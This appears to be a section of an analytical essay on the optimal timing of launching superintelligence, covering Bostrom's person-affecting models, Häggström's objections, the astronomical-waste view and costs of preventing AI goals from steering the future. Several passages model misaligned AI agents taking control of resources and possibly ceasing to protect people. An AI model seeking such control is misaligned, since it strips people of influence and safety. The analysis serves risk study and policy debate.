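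In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) account for the value of the resources AI agents use for themselves, which Jones's models leave out. They represent this value with a parameter, lambda, that runs from 0 to 1. At 0, those resources are a complete loss. At 1, AI agents count as humanity's successors, and their welfare could make up for a collapse in human consumption. They treat lambda as a choice for society, but a society could choose 1 and be mistaken about whether the agents have any welfare.

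## How the answer depends on whose lives count and on waiting

How much risk is worth taking depends on whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, a choice is good or bad because of how it affects people who already exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. On an impersonal view, the welfare of everyone who might ever live counts, including people who will be born only if humanity survives. Everyone alive today will die if medicine stays as it is, which is a strong reason to hurry on the person-affecting view, while the impersonal view gives a strong reason for caution because a permanent mistake could affect vastly more people than a delay would. Nick Bostrom has written a paper from each point of view.

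### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, though he doesn't claim it is the whole of ethics. He compares developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that an aligned superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. The average person would then live another 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone at once, launching still raises life expectancy as long as

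(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The table applies his formulas to other lifespans as well. In the last column, a year of life counts for 3% less for each year someone has to wait for it.

| Years left with superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking | With 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 15% |
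| 120 | 67% | 30% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 44% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 45% |

The second row is roughly what Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan would mean for someone aged 30. Discounting lowers the limits so much because most of the extra years are far away. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the present 40 years are worth about 18.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research is making the launch less dangerous, it may be better to wait, but some people will die in the meantime. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

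P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is today's yearly risk of death (2.5%), m₁ is the risk after a successful launch (0.07%), and r is the rate at which research shrinks the danger. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 10.5% and P* is 18.6%.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and another year of research would reduce it by about 2 percentage points. During that year, 2.5% of people would die, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of survival by about 2 points. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months.

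Very fast and very slow research both favour launching early. With a 50% initial risk, the best wait is 9.4 years if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If it removes 99% a year, about one year is enough. If it removes only 1% a year, launching at once is best, because too many people would die before the risk fell much.

Bostrom then adds discounting, a better quality of life after the launch, and risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately, so he assumes that twice as many good years are worth only about 1.7 times as much. The table shows the best length of time to wait when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

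| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life becomes twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The launch would still be dangerous after these waits. In the last row, the chance that it kills everyone is still 18% to 21%, whether the starting risk was 20%, 50% or 80%. A longer wait would lower that chance, but more of the people whose lives count in this model would die before the launch.

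The best launch date also differs from person to person. By the formula above, someone with 10 years left to live should want an immediate launch at any risk below about 48%. Someone with 60 years left would wait about four years if the risk started at 20%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

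### Reaching the capability quickly and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system powerful enough to matter and before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the real system, and even use it to help them, instead of guessing what it would be like.

In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away, and launching it today would carry a 50% risk. Five years of ordinary research would lower the risk to 39%. Once the system is finished, three and a half months of work on it would lower the risk to 27%, and another year would lower it to 20%. After that, research would remove only about 1 percentage point a year, too little to justify waiting longer, so the best pause is about 1.3 years.

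If people could also choose how soon the system arrived, the best plan in this scenario would be to build it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Skipping the first five years would raise the risk at launch from 20% to 26%, but people alive today would get the benefits five years sooner. The advice depends heavily on how much faster research goes once the system exists, and the rates in the model are assumed, not measured.

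A pause also gives people time to learn how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, they start out not knowing which of seven values, from 1% to 99%, the risk has, and they run a test each time research has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. Before the first test, about ten weeks into the pause, the average estimate of the risk would be 40%. A pass would lower it to about 24%, and a failure would raise it to about 64%. The best plan is therefore to let the test results decide when the pause ends, rather than fix a date in advance, and it helps only if the people in charge are willing to follow it.

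*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies a similar rule to an AI lab. Pausing for another month is worthwhile if that month's research removes more danger from later development than the lab's existing systems pose in the meantime. But compute keeps growing during a pause, so the lab has more of it when it restarts. Bostrom gives this as one way a pause could backfire, because a sudden jump in capability might be riskier than steady progress. A pause could also push the work into secret or military programmes, or become permanent.

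He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months, which is less than the 1.3 years in the scenario above. A longer pause would need an agreement between competitors or action by governments, either of which would make the side effects more likely.

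### Häggström and the forum discussion

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out most of what people care about. Many people want their grandchildren to have good lives and humanity to continue after them. Häggström suspects the average person would think it crazy to accept even a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

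Participants in a forum discussion of the paper raised similar points, and Bostrom answered several. He agreed that caring about one's children is a reason to wait longer, but pointed out that caring about one's parents is a reason to hurry. He said the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis, which he had set aside. On who should decide, he argued that working out the consequences can inform the choice whoever makes it.

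The reply about parents and children works only for people who are already alive. Future grandchildren would lose everything in an extinction, and nobody's concern for an elderly parent offsets that loss. Setting humanity's survival aside is legitimate in a philosophical exercise, but the resulting waiting times can't serve as advice to anyone who cares whether humanity survives.

One participant reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. That 10% is 112 years, almost three times what the average person has left today. With a 20% initial risk and 10% annual progress, the launch moved from 8 months to 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. By a rough calculation with the same model, someone who valued humanity's survival as highly as her own 1,400 years of life would wait about seven years, while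 someone who valued it at only 40 years of her own life would wait about 11 months.

It is hard to measure how much people value future generations. In the forum discussion, one side pointed out that governments plan to store nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years. The other side cited falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people don't consider extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. That study shows that most people are less concerned about future generations than Bostrom was in his earlier work, but not that they are indifferent.

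Other participants objected to the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom admitted that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, and denied that this made a 97% risk acceptable. He added that an immediate launch is not always best in his fuller models, even if people could live for a billion years. The first table above supports him, since the discounted limit is almost the same for 1,400 years as for an unlimited life. A much shorter lifespan would make a larger difference.

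The answer also depends on who gets the treatment. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, the world's average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, which would justify almost no risk to everyone else. And if other research slowed ageing without superintelligence, a much longer wait would be acceptable. Bostrom accepts this last point, and says that if people were safe individually and collectively, his approach would favour much slower development.

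Häggström worries mainly about how people will use the paper. He accuses Bostrom of arguing for speed while leaving himself room to say he was only exploring one ethical view. Bostrom states that the models support no particular policy. But when a forum participant predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, Bostrom conceded this was plausible.

### Counting everyone who might live

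Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the stars would lose the potential for about 100 trillion human lives, even if only biological humans settled them. But the stars will last for billions of years, so even a long delay would waste only a tiny fraction of the time available, while extinction would waste all of it.

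Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A delay of 10 million years would take away 1% of that time, which is about the same as a 1% chance of losing all of it. If the future would last only 10,000 years, a 1% chance of losing it would be equivalent to a delay of about 100 years.

The calculation also assumes that nothing else goes wrong during the delay. If other dangers, such as war or engineered pandemics, had a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilisation for good, a 10-year wait would cancel the benefit of cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point. The 10-million-year figure therefore reflects how little the delay itself matters on this view, but it doesn't mean that humanity could safely wait that long.

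The two papers differ mainly in which losses they count during the wait to launch AI. When only living people count, 2.5% of them die in each year of waiting. When everyone who might live counts, ordinary deaths barely change the total because new generations replace the old, and the main danger of waiting is that humanity dies out for some other reason. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) analyses this second case. The best time to launch is when another year of safety research would reduce the risk from AI by no more than the risk of extinction from other causes during that year.

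The table shows how much this changes the best length of time to wait if the initial risk is 20% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The yearly extinction risks are only illustrations.

| Whose lives count | Main yearly cost of waiting | Launch when the risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 2.5% of them die | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Everyone who might live | 0.1% risk of extinction | 0.9% | 29 years |
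| Everyone who might live | 0.01% risk of extinction | 0.09% | 51 years |

Research might not keep up that pace for decades, and slower progress would change these waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, even for humanity as a whole. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks. Sharing safety techniques could therefore sometimes make extinction more likely. For example, if a technique reduced the risk from 40% to 15%, someone who had been holding back for her own sake might decide to launch, although people who cared about future generations would still want to wait.

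Bostrom's papers address different questions, so they don't contradict each other. He had already noted in 2003 that people who care only about existing lives should give more weight to speed.

### What lost influence costs on each view

Both papers deal mainly with extinction rather than lost influence. The earlier formula for the value of a future shared with AI agents leads to a rough estimate of the long-run loss:

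Expected loss = p × s × (1 − v)

where p is the chance that AI goals end up directing a large part of the future, and s and v are again the agents' share of resources and the relative worth of each unit they use. As an illustration, suppose there is a 20% chance that AI goals direct 90% of all resources, and that each unit is worth 30% of what human goals would have made of it. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 12.6% of the future's value.

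| Change one number | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6% |
| Chance of 5% instead of 20% | 3.2% |
| Chance of 50% | 31.5% |
| Share of 30% instead of 90% | 4.2% |
| Share of 100% | 14% |
| Each unit worth 90% instead of 30% | 1.8% |
| Each unit worth nothing | 18% |
| Each unit does half as much harm as human goals would do good | 27% |
| AI goals keep control for only a tenth of the future | 1.3% |

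The loss would range from 0.15%, if the chance, the share and the worth of each unit all took their most favourable values in the table, to 75%, if all three took their least favourable. That range is too wide to treat 12.6% as a forecast, but even a loss of 1% or 2% would be enormous on an impersonal view. If human goals would achieve only a small part of what is possible, the percentages apply to that smaller amount.

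People alive today might bear very little of this loss. If the future could hold 100 trillion lives and the loss were spread evenly over all of them, today's 8 billion people would bear 0.008% of it.

A more direct way to estimate their loss is to calculate how much poorer they would be. Suppose AI makes the world 1,000 times richer per person and people keep only 10% of the resources. They would still be 100 times richer than today. In Jones's measure with a gamma of 2, their welfare would be only 0.13% lower than if they had kept everything. A 20% chance of this outcome gives an expected loss of 0.026%. With logarithmic utility instead, the same chance gives an expected loss of 3.6%.

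These figures justify very different lengths of delay. If superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years, each year of waiting would reduce the average living person's expected future by about 2.4%. Eliminating an expected loss of 0.026% would then justify waiting about four days, and eliminating a loss of 3.6% would justify waiting about a year and a half. On an impersonal view, eliminating the 12.6% loss would justify waiting about 135 years if other dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, or about 13 years if they had a 1% chance.

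Bostrom draws a similar conclusion about misaligned AI. His limits apply to the chance of extinction, and a misaligned superintelligence might leave people alive, so he says the tolerable chance of misalignment could be as high as 100% under his assumptions.

That conclusion requires people to be safe after they lose control. Someone with a life expectancy of 1,400 years would depend on the agents' goodwill for all that time. If each year brought a 0.5% chance that the agents stopped protecting people, her life expectancy would fall to 175 years. A 20% chance of losing control to such agents would therefore shorten her expected life by 17.5%, a larger share than the 12.6% long-run loss. Even people who care only about themselves have more reason to care who controls the distant future if they expect to live longer.

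### Whether prevention costs less than stopping growth

Christiano thought that keeping machine goals from steering the future would mean giving up much less than preventing growth would. This is plausible if people can make AI agents share human goals, because those agents could then run companies and invent medicines as quickly as agents with other goals. It is much less plausible if people have to keep making the important decisions themselves.

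The table compares four measures, assuming the whole world adopts each one and growth then returns to its previous rate. The third row uses the effect of a 5% capital tax when capital would otherwise earn 20%. The fourth uses Growiec and Prettner's assumption that growth would be 1.75% with people in charge and 30% with AI in charge.

| Measure | Cost to people now alive | Delay to the long-run future |
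|---|---|---|
| Spend $100 billion a year on alignment | About 0.08% of world output | Almost none |
| Pause for one year before deployment | About 2.4% of expected life, if AI would stop ageing | 1 year |
| Tax capital for 20 years | An economy less than half as large at the end | Under 5 years |
| Keep all important decisions with people for 20 years | An economy about 130 times smaller at the end | About 19 years |

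Christiano's claim easily holds for the first measure, alignment research, which barely reduces growth and could be worthwhile even for people who care only about those now alive. With a gamma of 2 and 40 years of life in the richer world, spending $100 billion a year for ten years would be worth the cost if it cut the chance of losing influence from 20% to about 17.7%. But nobody knows whether it would reduce the risk that much, and funding can't improve safety much if researchers don't know which problems to work on.

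The fourth measure, human control of every major decision, means giving up nearly as much as preventing growth altogether, so the claim fails if that measure is the only reliable safeguard. Less might be lost if people decided what projects are for and let agents run them, or checked a random sample of the agents' decisions. Banning AI agents from owning property might also lose little, since people could still use the agents' work, but the ban might not cover capital that agents only manage.

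On an impersonal view, lost growth matters much less. Even the measure that gives up the most growth delays the future by only about 19 years, and that delay could be worth accepting to remove a 12.6% loss, as long as other dangers stayed small. People now alive would have far more to lose, and governments would need their support. A measure that requires them to give up most of the growth they could have enjoyed is unlikely to last 20 years, however good it would be for later generations.

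On both views, prevention requires a larger sacrifice from countries that act alone. Suppose two blocs of countries have equally large economies, and only one adopts the capital tax. If the taxed bloc grows by 15% a year while the other grows by 20%, its share of their combined output will fall from half to 30% after 20 years. If shares of the world's resources then became fixed, the taxed bloc would have permanently lost 20 percentage points of long-run influence. That could be worse for its goals than the danger it was trying to prevent, especially if the other bloc had handed its economy to misaligned agents. Christiano's claim therefore depends on coordination for measures that slow growth, but not for alignment research, which a country can fund by itself and share with everyone.
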